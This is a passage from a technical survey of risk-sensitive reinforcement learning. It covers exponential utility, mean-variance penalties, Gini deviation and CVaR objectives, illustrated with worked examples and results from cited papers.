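$$V(s,y) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V\big(s',\, y + r(s,a)\big),$$

with $V = u(y)$ at the end. This is an ordinary decision problem on a larger set of states, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, and dynamic programming (working backwards from the last step) finds it. In the example, $V(\text{Choice}, 0) = 1$ and $V(\text{Choice}, 4) = 2.32$, and their average is the 1.66 in the table. A designer who dislikes a single payment at the end can pay the increase $u(y + r) - u(y)$ at each step, as with rewards on the full history.

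If the return is discounted, the agent also needs to know how much the next reward will count. In the 2014 paper on which this method is based, Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder therefore added a second number to the state, the current discount $\gamma^t$. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe running value iteration (repeated application of the recursion) twice, once from the lowest possible remaining return and once from the highest. The two runs converge to the true value from below and above, so the gap between them bounds the error.

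Ávila Pires and colleagues track only one number, a running total of reward that they divide by $\gamma$ after every step. This works only if multiplying all returns by $\gamma$ leaves their ranking by expected utility unchanged. The square root meets this condition because the multiplication scales every expected utility by $\sqrt\gamma$. However, their guarantee for infinite horizons also requires a utility with bounded slope, and the square root's slope is infinite at zero.

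The rewards determine how much larger the problem becomes. With 100 states, 50 steps and whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, the total can take 501 values, which makes up to 50,100 pairs of state and total. A computer can handle that easily. Discounting can produce many more totals, because the order of the rewards then matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty rewards of 0 or 1 can produce $2^{20}$ different totals, more than a million. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, consider the method to require much more computation in practice than planning on the original states. The totals can be rounded to a grid, or the total can be given to a neural network as an extra input, as Ávila Pires and colleagues do, but then the solution is approximate.

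Applying the utility to each reward instead of the total avoids the extra state. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses a refined form of this idea, in which each reward $r$ becomes $t + g(r - t)$ for a utility $g$ and an adjustable threshold $t$. For a fixed $t$ this is a Markov reward, so standard algorithms can optimise it. But adding up the utilities of the rewards is not the same as taking the utility of their total. With a square-root utility, a run that always earns 0 and then 2 scores 1.41, while a run that always earns 1 twice scores 2, even though both have a certain total of 2. The three policies in the Low–High example also get the same score, despite total returns with variances of 0.5, 0 and 1, because each single reward has the same distribution under all of them. The method is sound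 for limiting the risk at each stage, which is what Lee and colleagues want, but it does not measure the risk of the total return.

### Exponential utility

One family of curved utilities needs no record of past reward. Let $u(G) = 1 - e^{-\lambda G}$, where a larger $\lambda > 0$ means a stronger aversion to risk. If the agent has collected $y$ and the rest of the run will bring a random $G'$, then

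$$\mathbb{E}[u(y + G')] = 1 - e^{-\lambda y}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G'}\big].$$

The collected reward appears only in a positive factor, so the best continuation minimizes $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda G'}]$ for every $y$. With $\lambda = \ln 2$, the utility is $1 - 2^{-G}$, and the safe 1 and the gamble compare as follows.

| Collected so far | Square root: safe, gamble | $1 - 2^{-G}$: safe, gamble |
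|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.87 | 0.500, 0.438 |
| 4 | 2.24, 2.32 | 0.969, 0.965 |

Once the agent has collected 4, the gap between the last two options shrinks by a factor of 16, but the agent still prefers the safe option. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient is $\lambda$ at every return. This is convenient, but it is also a substantive assumption, because an agent that turns the gamble down when it has nothing must also turn it down when it has a million. A designer who wants the agent's choices to depend on its wealth has to accept the larger state.

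The certainty equivalent of this utility is

$$U_\lambda(G) = -\frac1\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda G}\big],$$

which, up to its sign, is known as the entropic risk measure. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it into decision processes in 1972, and their recursion for an undiscounted return over a fixed number of steps is

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac1\lambda \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\lambda V_{t+1}(s')}, \qquad V_t(s) = \max_a Q_t(s,a),$$

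with $V = 0$ after the last step. It differs from the standard recursion in one place, where the certainty equivalent of the next value replaces its average. The resulting policy is deterministic and looks only at the state and the step number, a result that *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) restates. Apart from the mean, no other continuous objective on the undiscounted return allows exact planning of this kind on the original states, as Marthe and colleagues prove.

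For small $\lambda$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$U_\lambda(G) \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{\lambda}{2} \operatorname{Var}(G).$$

The gamble on 0 or 3 has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the approximation and the exact certainty equivalent are both 1.39, so the gamble is better than the safe 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the approximation is poor, at 0.38 against an exact value of 0.64, but both are below 1, so the safe option is better either way. The exact value falls below 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.48. Many papers write $\lambda$ with the opposite sign, so that the approximation becomes the mean plus $\lambda/2$ times the variance and a negative $\lambda$ means risk aversion. Marthe and colleagues use this convention, but their formula for a normally distributed return omits the factor 1/2.

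A large $\lambda$ makes the expected exponential hard to estimate from samples. At $\lambda = 1$, a run that returns 10 less than usual weighs about 22,000 times as much in the average as a usual one. A few rare runs may then determine the result, and a modest sample may contain none of them.

### Exponential utility as a sum with a variable discount

In the recursion for exponential utility from the discussion of the five axioms, each step pays $1 - e^{-\lambda r}$ and discounts everything after it by $e^{-\lambda r}$. Applying the recursion step after step turns the utility into a sum:

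$$1 - e^{-\lambda G} = \sum_{t \ge 0} e^{-\lambda (r_0 + \ldots + r_{t-1})} \left(1 - e^{-\lambda r_t}\right).$$

With $\lambda = \ln 2$ and rewards of 1 and then 3, the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac78 = \tfrac{15}{16}$, which equals $1 - 2^{-4}$.

With non-negative rewards, the discounts can be read as survival probabilities. If the run stops at random after each step with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda r}$, and the agent receives a single reward of 1 when this happens, then the run avoids a random stop with probability $e^{-\lambda G}$, and the expected value of this reward is the expected utility. The modified process is a standard undiscounted problem. Later rewards add less after large early ones because the run has probably already stopped. If some rewards are negative, the identity still holds for finite episodes, but the corresponding discounts exceed 1 and cannot be probabilities.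 In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward to make them all non-negative fixes this without changing the ranking of policies.

This does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a fixed discount. The identity also meets their other requirement, because it holds for every conceivable sequence. Using it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a separate discount for each transition. This is a small change to most algorithms and adds much less overhead than storing the collected reward.

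### Discounting the return

The identity above is for an undiscounted return. If the return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma < 1$, the term for step $t$ contains $1 - e^{-\lambda \gamma^t r_t}$, which depends on the step number as well as the reward. The collected reward still drops out of the decision, but time does not. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel gave the corresponding recursion in 1987. For the certainty equivalent it reads

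$$V(s; \lambda) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) - \frac1\lambda \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\lambda\gamma V(s';\, \lambda\gamma)} \right\}.$$

On the right-hand side, $\lambda\gamma$ replaces $\lambda$. After $t$ steps the effective risk aversion is $\lambda\gamma^t$, because discounting shrinks later gambles and smaller gambles are less risky. The agent gradually becomes risk-neutral, so its best action in a given state may change over time.

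Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through an example that Stratton Jaquette published in 1976. At every second step, the agent chooses between a bold gamble, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a cautious one, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. The bold gamble has the higher mean, 2 against 1.4. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the effective risk aversion is 1 at the first choice and 1/4 at the second. The certainty equivalent of the bold gamble is 0.67 at the first choice and 1.52 at the second, while that of the cautious gamble is 1.10 and then 1.26. The optimal policy is therefore to choose the cautious gamble the first time and the bold one every time after that, even though the agent faces the same state at each choice.

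An agent that replans at the second choice, with $\lambda$ set back to 1, will be cautious again and never carry out its original plan. Jaquette proved that in a finite process the optimal policy stays the same from some step onwards, and *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) uses this result to explain why stationary behaviour can eventually emerge.

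In 1975 Evan Porteus had studied a recursion that keeps $\lambda$ fixed:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\lambda} \ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\lambda V(s')} \right\}.$$

This is a nested risk measure, which evaluates the uncertainty about the next value separately at each step. It guarantees a stationary deterministic optimal policy, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes, but it is a different objective. In Jaquette's example, it makes the agent cautious forever.

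*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, T A and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that learn Porteus's solution from experience. It cites a result for processes with non-negative rewards in which every stationary policy eventually reaches an end state. In these processes, the optimal value of the substitute, expressed as an expected exponential, exceeds the best value that a stationary policy can achieve on the original objective by at most $K(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ is an upper bound on the expected episode length. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so with $K = 20$ the bound is of some use at $\gamma = 0.99$, where it is 0.2, but has no effect at $\gamma = 0.9$, where it is 2.

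One of the two algorithms learns the exponential directly, since a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. The other learns its logarithm, so it needs a second, faster running average inside the logarithm. Naskar and colleagues prove that the error of both falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ updates. They also tested both on a grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along the bottom, where the reward is $-1$ for each step and $-30$ for a fall. With almost no aversion to risk, the first algorithm learned a path close to the edge, as ordinary Q-learning did. With strong aversion, both algorithms took safer routes, and the first was more consistent over ten repetitions. The test shows that the substitute produces cautious behaviour, but not how close that behaviour comes to the optimum of the original objective. The bound cannot be used to estimate this gap because the rewards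 are negative.

### Reaching a target

Some tasks either succeed or fail, such as when a fund must be able to pay its pensions or a courier must arrive before the gate closes. The natural objective is then the probability that the return exceeds a target $g$. This is also an expected utility, with $u(G) = 1$ if $G > g$ and 0 otherwise, but $u$ is a step function and therefore not concave.

With a target of 4.5, the same choice between a safe 1 and a gamble on 0 or 3 depends on how much the agent has already collected. With 4, it should play safe, since 5 is enough. With 2, it should gamble, because the safe option is sure to fail and the gamble succeeds half of the time. With nothing, it cannot succeed, so both options are equally good under this objective. A trailing football team similarly sends its goalkeeper forward in the last minute, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing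 by one. This objective would be dangerous for a pension fund, because it does not account for how far the return falls short.

Adding the collected reward to the state solves the problem for finite episodes without discounting. If this running total starts at $-g$, where $g$ is the target return, its distance below zero is the reward still missing, and one agent can learn to handle many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this method for a related utility, the negative distance between the return and the target. For example, an optimal agent that earns 1 per apple and starts at −3 collects exactly three apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach various requested scores in the video game Pong.

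Dynamic programming can fail for the threshold objective when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted. In a counterexample by Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent succeeds if its return is above 0. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the other, waiting, gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Waiting one more step never lowers the probability of success, as long as the agent ends the episode later. At every step, waiting therefore looks as good as ending the episode, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never earns any reward.

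The jump in the utility causes this failure. A continuous alternative is to minimise the expected shortfall from the target, $\mathbb{E}[\max(g - G, 0)]$. If some policy is certain to reach the target, the minimum is zero and every optimal policy is also certain to reach it. If no policy can reach the target, the objective still ranks policies by how far they fall short on average. With nothing collected and a target of 4.5, the safe option falls short by 3.5 and the gamble by 3 on average, so the agent should gamble.

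## Penalising variance

For weak risk aversion, exponential utility is close to the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. Many designers optimise that expression directly:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - \lambda \operatorname{Var}_\pi(G), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

Penalising variance goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, and it suits tasks in which consistency is valuable in itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a factory where the goal is to deposit as much material as possible on components while keeping the components alike.

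The right $\lambda$ depends on the unit of reward. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so the designer has to divide $\lambda$ by 100 to keep the same ranking of policies.

### Turning down a free reward

With $\lambda = 1$, an even chance of 0 or 4 has mean 2 and variance 4, so it scores $2 - 4 = -2$. A sure 0 scores higher, at 0, even though the gamble never returns less than 0. In general, a prize $x$ won with probability $p$ scores $px\,[1 - \lambda(1-p)x]$, which is negative when $\lambda(1-p)x$ exceeds 1. At $\lambda = 1$, an even chance of any prize above 2 therefore scores lower than a sure 0.

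Now let the agent receive 0 or 4 with equal probability and then choose whether to take another 4 or decline it.

| Plan for the second 4 | Returns | Mean | Variance | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 0 or 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Always take | 4 or 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Take only after 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Take only after 4 | 0 or 8 | 4 | 16 | −12 |

Under the best plan, the agent declines the second reward of 4 whenever it has received the first. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that, after unexpectedly large early rewards, a decision maker may seek losses in this way to keep the variance small.

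The agent may also abandon the plan halfway. Once it has received the first 4, it can choose a certain total of 8 or 4, and 8 now scores higher under the same criterion. An agent that replans at this point therefore always takes the second 4, a policy that scores only 2 when evaluated from the start. Moghimi and Ku (2025) discuss such conflicts between early and late choices, called time inconsistency, in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. To score 4, the agent has to commit to its first plan. That is sensible for a supplier whose customer needs exactly 4 units a day, but hard to defend if the reward is money.

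### Evaluation and optimisation

In 1982 Matthew Sobel published a recursion for the variance of the discounted return under a fixed stationary policy. If $V(s)$ is the mean return from state $s$ and $\sigma^2(s)$ its variance, then

$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s))^2\big] + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(s')\big],$$

where the expectations average over the action and the next state $s'$. The first term measures how much the mean return differs between the branches that the run may take next. The second is the variance that remains within those branches. Once $V$ is known, this is a system of linear equations with one equation per state, so evaluating the variance takes little more work than evaluating the mean.

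Finding the best policy is much harder. Dynamic programming improves each continuation separately, which works for the mean because a higher $V(s')$ can only raise $V(s)$. With a variance penalty, improving a continuation can lower the score of the whole plan. In the example, taking the second 4 after a first 4 raises the continuation's score from 0 to 4 but lowers the whole plan's score from 4 to 2, because it moves the means of the two branches apart. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) points out that Sobel's paper presented no optimisation algorithm.

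Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy for a known finite-horizon process has a mean return of at least $m$ and a variance of at most $v$. This holds whether the policy may use the full history or only the state and the reward collected so far, and whether or not it may randomise. So no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. A fair coin flip determines whether the episode ends with a return of 0 or the agent goes through a chain of states, one for each number. In each state, the agent chooses to gain or lose the corresponding number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses in the chain also sum to 0. With 3, 5 and 8, the agent can achieve this by gaining 3 and 5 and losing 8. For a long list of large numbers, finding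 such choices may take exponentially long.

The theorem concerns thresholds, but its construction also covers the penalised score if the chain gives an extra reward of 1 and $\lambda = 1$. No policy can then score more than 1/4, and a policy scores 1/4 only if the chain's return is always exactly 1, which again requires an equal split.

If rewards are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$ and the episode has $T$ steps, the collected reward takes at most $2KT+1$ values. Both $\mathbb{E}[G]$ and $\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ are linear in the occupancy of the enlarged states, so a linear programme can decide in time polynomial in $K$ whether some policy has a mean of exactly $m$ and a variance of at most $v$. For a mean of at least $m$, Mannor and Tsitsiklis provide an approximation and leave open whether an exact algorithm can run in time polynomial in $K$.

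The problem is harder when policies can depend only on the state and the step number, even though restricting the agent's memory simplifies most planning problems. It is then strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. The proof uses only rewards of −1, 0 and 1.

### A search over one number

The mean is the point from which the expected squared distance is smallest, so

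$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \min_c \mathbb{E}\big[(G-c)^2\big].$$

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, use this identity to rewrite the problem as

$$\max_\pi J_\lambda(\pi) = \max_c \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G - \lambda (G-c)^2\big].$$

For a fixed $c$, the inner problem is to maximise an expected utility of the return, which the agent can do by adding the collected reward to the state. Some deterministic policy on the enlarged state is therefore optimal. Under a hard limit on variance, however, the best policy may have to be random. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble with mean 1 and variance 1, where the variance may not exceed 1/2. The only deterministic policy within the limit takes the 0, but an agent that gambles with probability 1/4 also stays within it and earns 0.25 on average.

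The inner utility also explains the odd behaviour in the example. It rises until $G = c + 1/(2\lambda)$ and then falls. At the best $c$, which is 4, it peaks at a return of 4.5, so a return of 8 is worse than a return of 4. An agent that replans after the first 4 in effect moves $c$ to 8.

At the best $c$, the inner problem has an ordinary reward on the enlarged state that makes the right plan optimal. However, this reward cannot rank all policies correctly, and the designer has to find $c$ first.

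Xia and Yu consider it intractable to try every $c$, and propose instead to set $c$ to the mean of the current policy, solve the inner problem, and repeat. The score never falls, and the procedure stops at a local optimum. It can miss the best plan, as it does in the example when it starts from "always take", which has a mean of 6. With $c = 6$, a return of 8 has utility 4 and a return of 4 has utility 0, so taking the second 4 remains the best choice after either first reward. The procedure stops with a score of 2. As a function of $c$, the best inner value peaks at 4 when $c = 4$ and at 2 when $c = 6$, with a local minimum between them at $c = 5.5$.

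Xia and Yu prove that their procedure finds the global optimum if states and actions are continuous, form convex sets, and affect rewards and next states linearly. They tested it on a portfolio problem with four periods, three risky securities and a safe one that pays 4% per period. $c$ converged to 10.1 from each of five starting values between 2 and 20, in agreement with the formula that Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng derived in 2000. The investor starts with a wealth of 1, and expected wealth can grow tenfold because the model allows unlimited borrowing. In a nonlinear inventory problem, the procedure found only local optima.

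Searching a grid of values for $c$ is slower but safer. If neighbouring values are $\delta$ apart, one of them lies within $\delta/2$ of the optimal policy's mean, so the best policy found loses at most $\lambda\delta^2/4$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 0.0025. The search requires solving one inner problem per grid value, which is practical when the collected reward takes few values.

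### The variance of single rewards

Some methods penalise a different variance. Pick a step of the run at random, with earlier steps more likely in proportion to the discount, and call its reward $R$. Its variance depends only on the occupancy measure:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)^2 - \Big(\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

In 1989 Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee studied a penalty of this type as an optimisation problem over state-action frequencies. The problem always has a deterministic stationary optimum. Its objective, $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\operatorname{Var}(R)$, is the maximum over constants $c$ of the expected value of the Markov reward $r - \lambda(r-c)^2$. For each $c$, some deterministic policy maximises this expected value, and at the best $c$ that policy also maximises the original objective. Geometrically, the objective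 is a convex function of occupancy, so it reaches its maximum over the occupancy polytope at a corner.

The per-step variance and the return variance can differ widely. The three policies in the Low–High example all have a per-step variance of 1/4, although their return variances differ. The per-step variance gives an upper bound on the return variance, $\operatorname{Var}(G) \le \operatorname{Var}(R)/(1-\gamma)^2$, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is 10,000 times the per-step variance.

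*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows the opposite problem in a maze where each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a fixed bonus. Nothing on the safe route is random, so the return has no variance. Yet raising the bonus from 10 to 20 raises the per-step variance from 10 to about 36, because the bonus is then further from the other rewards. A per-step penalty is reasonable if fluctuations within a run do harm, as in a power supply, but when used as a substitute for penalising the variance of the return, it can penalise the agent for reaching the goal.

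### Learning from sampled runs

When the process is unknown or very large, the usual approach is a policy gradient: run the current policy, estimate how its score changes with its parameters $\theta$, and adjust them accordingly. For the variance, the required gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \operatorname{Var}(G) = \nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[G]\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G].$$

The last term is a product of two expectations, and estimating both from the same runs gives a biased result. With a single run, the estimate of the product averages to $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[G^2]$, so the whole expression averages to $-\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[G^2]$ and the penalty pushes squared returns up. The standard remedy, double sampling, uses one set of runs to estimate $\mathbb{E}[G]$ and an independent set to estimate its gradient. Using the variable $c$ avoids the problem, because only one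 expectation remains for a fixed $c$. Tengyang Xie and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in 2018.

Mean-variance policy iteration, which Shangtong Zhang, Bo Liu and Shimon Whiteson proposed in 2021, applies the same identity to single rewards. It sets $c$ to the current average reward per step and trains any standard algorithm on

$$\hat r = r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda c\, r,$$

then updates $c$ and repeats. Its convenience comes at a price. Early in training, $c$ may be about −1 in the maze. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a goal bonus of 40 then becomes $40 - 160 - 8 = -128$, and the agent learns to avoid the goal.

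Other methods train a second network, a variance critic, alongside the one that estimates the mean. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, use the spread of the value estimates instead of a second critic. One version measures how much an estimate has moved during training. The other compares several copies of the value table, each of which learns from a random half of the observed transitions. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, the first version cut the standard deviation of the episode return by 63%, and so its variance by about 86%. But the method subtracts its penalty at every step, and the spread of an estimate also reflects how much the agent has yet to learn. The convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, so it does not guarantee that the total return has low variance.

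### Gini deviation and other measures of spread

Even with unbiased estimates, squared returns make the gradient noisy and sensitive to the scale of rewards. Luo and colleagues therefore replace the variance with the Gini deviation, half the expected gap between the returns of two independent runs:

$$\operatorname{GD}(G) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,|G - G'|.$$

Squaring the gap inside the expectation would give the variance. Without the square, the measure is in the same unit as the mean, and $\lambda$ no longer depends on the choice of unit. (The paper also gives $\sqrt3$ times the Gini deviation as a lower bound on the variance. The bound holds for the standard deviation; for the variance it already fails when the return is uniform between 0 and 1.)

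The replacement also fixes the dominance problem when $\lambda \le 1$. Since $\mathbb{E}[G] - \operatorname{GD}(G)$ equals the expected value of the lower return from two runs, a gamble that is never worse can't score worse. At $\lambda = 1$, the even chance of 0 or 4 scores 1, which beats a sure 0. "Always take" scores 5, while the plan that turns down a reward scores 4. A larger $\lambda$ brings the problem back. At $\lambda = 3$, the gamble scores −1, which is worse than a sure 0.

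In the maze experiment, the short route crosses a cell with a reward of −15, −1 or 13, with a mean of −1, while a slightly longer route avoids it. With a goal bonus of 20, the variance gradient with double sampling learned the safe route well, and mean-variance policy iteration also found it. With a bonus of 40, which leaves the return variance of the safe route unchanged, the variance gradients did worse and policy iteration failed. In a lunar-landing game with a noisy reward on the right half of the ground, none of the variance-based methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method earned about as much reward as a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often. Policy iteration did learn to avoid noisy regions in three simulated robot tasks.

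*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to nine measures of spread and derived an unbiased gradient estimate for the Gini deviation. Variance and its one-sided version, which counts only returns below the mean, had by far the noisiest gradients in the maze. In the landing game, the agent landed on the left more than 80% of the time with four measures: the Gini deviation, the mean absolute deviation, the one-sided standard deviation and the gap between the mean and CVaR. With the ordinary standard deviation, it did so less than 60% of the time. The Gini and CVaR measures were the most reliable across all tasks. Every task added noise to a region that the agent could avoid with little loss of return, so the results are weak evidence about problems in which avoiding risk means giving up a lot of return.

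*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) compares ways of training agents from a fixed dataset. In a maze with teleporters, a simulated robot reached its goal in 38% of attempts when it learned from ordinary expected returns and in 54% with CVaR. The paper's own method, which smoothly reweights the whole return distribution, outperformed both of these and a mean-variance penalty. Success rates measure average performance, so aversion to variance helped the agent here to learn from unreliable data, whether or not its user dislikes risk.

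## Tail risk and conditional value-at-risk

A variance penalty can make an agent turn down free reward. Someone who fears only bad outcomes needs an objective based on the lower tail of the return distribution. The two usual choices, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, come from finance.

### Value-at-risk and the average below it

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the return that separates the worst fraction α of runs from the rest. Suppose the return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and let α be 1/2. The worst half of the runs then consists of all the runs that return 0 and half of those that return 1, so the VaR is 1. The main objection to VaR is that it doesn't depend on how bad the returns below it are. In this example, it would still be 1 if the runs that return 0 returned −1,000 instead.

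CVaR averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/2}(G) = \frac{\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1}{1/2} = 0.5.$$

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) defines CVaR as the expected return given that the return is no higher than the VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) points out that this definition is correct for continuous distributions. But in the example, it would include all the runs that return 1 and give 0.67.

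### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For a score ρ of a random return, where higher is better, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $X$ is never below $Y$, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to the score.
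- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(cX) = c\,\rho(X)$ for $c \ge 0$.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X+Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, so pooling two risks never looks worse than holding them separately. (For losses the inequality turns round and the property is subadditivity.)

VaR fails the last one. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. At level 5%, each loan has a VaR of 0, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one of them loses is 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair is −100. CVaR is −80 for each loan and −103 for the pair, which is better than the sum of the separate CVaRs, −160. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows that CVaR is coherent even for distributions with jumps, such as this one.

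Mean minus variance fails monotonicity, so an agent maximizing it can reject free reward. The certainty equivalent of exponential utility fails positive homogeneity, since doubling a gamble makes it less than twice as attractive. This is arguably an advantage, because losing a million can be more than ten times as bad as losing a hundred thousand. Coherence is a reasonable default for money that an institution can pool and divide, but a sensible objective need not be coherent.

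### CVaR as a maximum over one number

CVaR seems to require sorting the runs first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round this for investment portfolios. In terms of returns, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac1\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[(b-G)_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the average shortfall below $b$. For the returns 0, 1 and 2 at level 1/2:

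- At $b=0$ there is no shortfall, and the expression is 0.
- At $b=1$ the average shortfall is 1/4, which gives $1 - 2\cdot\tfrac14 = 0.5$.
- At $b=2$ the average shortfall is 1, which gives $2 - 2 = 0$.

The maximum is 0.5, as before. Raising $b$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount, while the second term subtracts $\Pr(G<b)/\alpha$ times that amount. The objective therefore increases until a share α of the runs lies below $b$, so the best $b$ is the VaR and the maximum is the CVaR.

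### The budget method

The agent described earlier receives 0 or 4 with equal probability and then, in the state Choice, takes either a certain 1 or a gamble on 0 or 3. It now maximises CVaR at level 2/3.

| Policy at Choice | Returns | CVaR at level 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 or 5 | 2.00 |
| Always gamble | 0, 3, 4 or 7 | 2.13 |
| Safe after 0, gamble after 4 | 1 (half the runs), 4 or 7 | 1.75 |
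| Gamble after 0, safe after 4 | 0, 3 or 5 (half the runs) | 2.38 |

The best plan is to gamble after a 0 and play safe after a 4, the opposite of the best plan under the square-root utility. All runs that begin with a 0 belong to the worst two thirds, so after a 0 the agent should maximise its mean by gambling. Of the runs that begin with a 4, only the worst third count, so the agent should then play safe. Moghimi and Ku describe this growing caution after good luck as a typical, if unintuitive, feature of CVaR applied to the total return. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do better than 2.13 here, even if it randomises.

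In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed how to find such plans by dynamic programming. Their method starts from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Because the maximum over policies and the maximum over $b$ can change places,

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{ b - \frac1\alpha \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(b-G)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $b$, the inner problem is to minimise the expected amount by which the return falls short of $b$. As with other expected utilities, this can be solved by adding information to the state. Here the state also includes a budget $c$, the amount still needed to reach the target. The budget starts at $b$ and becomes $(c-r)/\gamma$ after each reward $r$, and the agent receives a penalty of $(c)_+$ at the end. The designer then compares the results for different values of $b$.

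| b | Missing at the end, after 0: safe, gamble | Missing at the end, after 4: safe, gamble | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2, 1.5 | 0, 0 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 4, 3.5 | 0, 0.5 | 2.38 |
| 7 | 6, 5.5 | 2, 1.5 | 1.75 |

At $b=5$, the agent gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 4, which is the best plan in the earlier table. At any other $b$, the score is only a lower bound on the CVaR of the policy found with that $b$.

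For a single policy the expression is concave in $b$, but the maximum over several policies need not be. At level 0.45, the score in this example peaks at 1 when $b=1$, dips to 0.89 at $b=2$ and reaches its maximum of 1.33 at $b=3$. A search over $b$ that only moves uphill may stop at the lower peak, but scanning a grid avoids this.

No reward function ranks all policies by CVaR, but with the right $b$, an ordinary reward on the enlarged state makes the policy with the best CVaR optimal.

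### Static and nested risk

CVaR of the total return is a static risk measure because it is applied once, to the distribution of returns over whole runs. As with a variance penalty, the agent may abandon its plan halfway. Suppose it plans to gamble at Choice if it has received 0, but when it gets there it applies the same criterion to the remaining return. At level 2/3, the gamble has a CVaR of 0.75 and the safe option has a CVaR of 1, so the agent plays safe instead. An agent that always reconsiders like this plays safe every time, and its total return has a CVaR of 2 instead of 2.38.

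Nested risk avoids the conflict by building the later evaluation into the objective:

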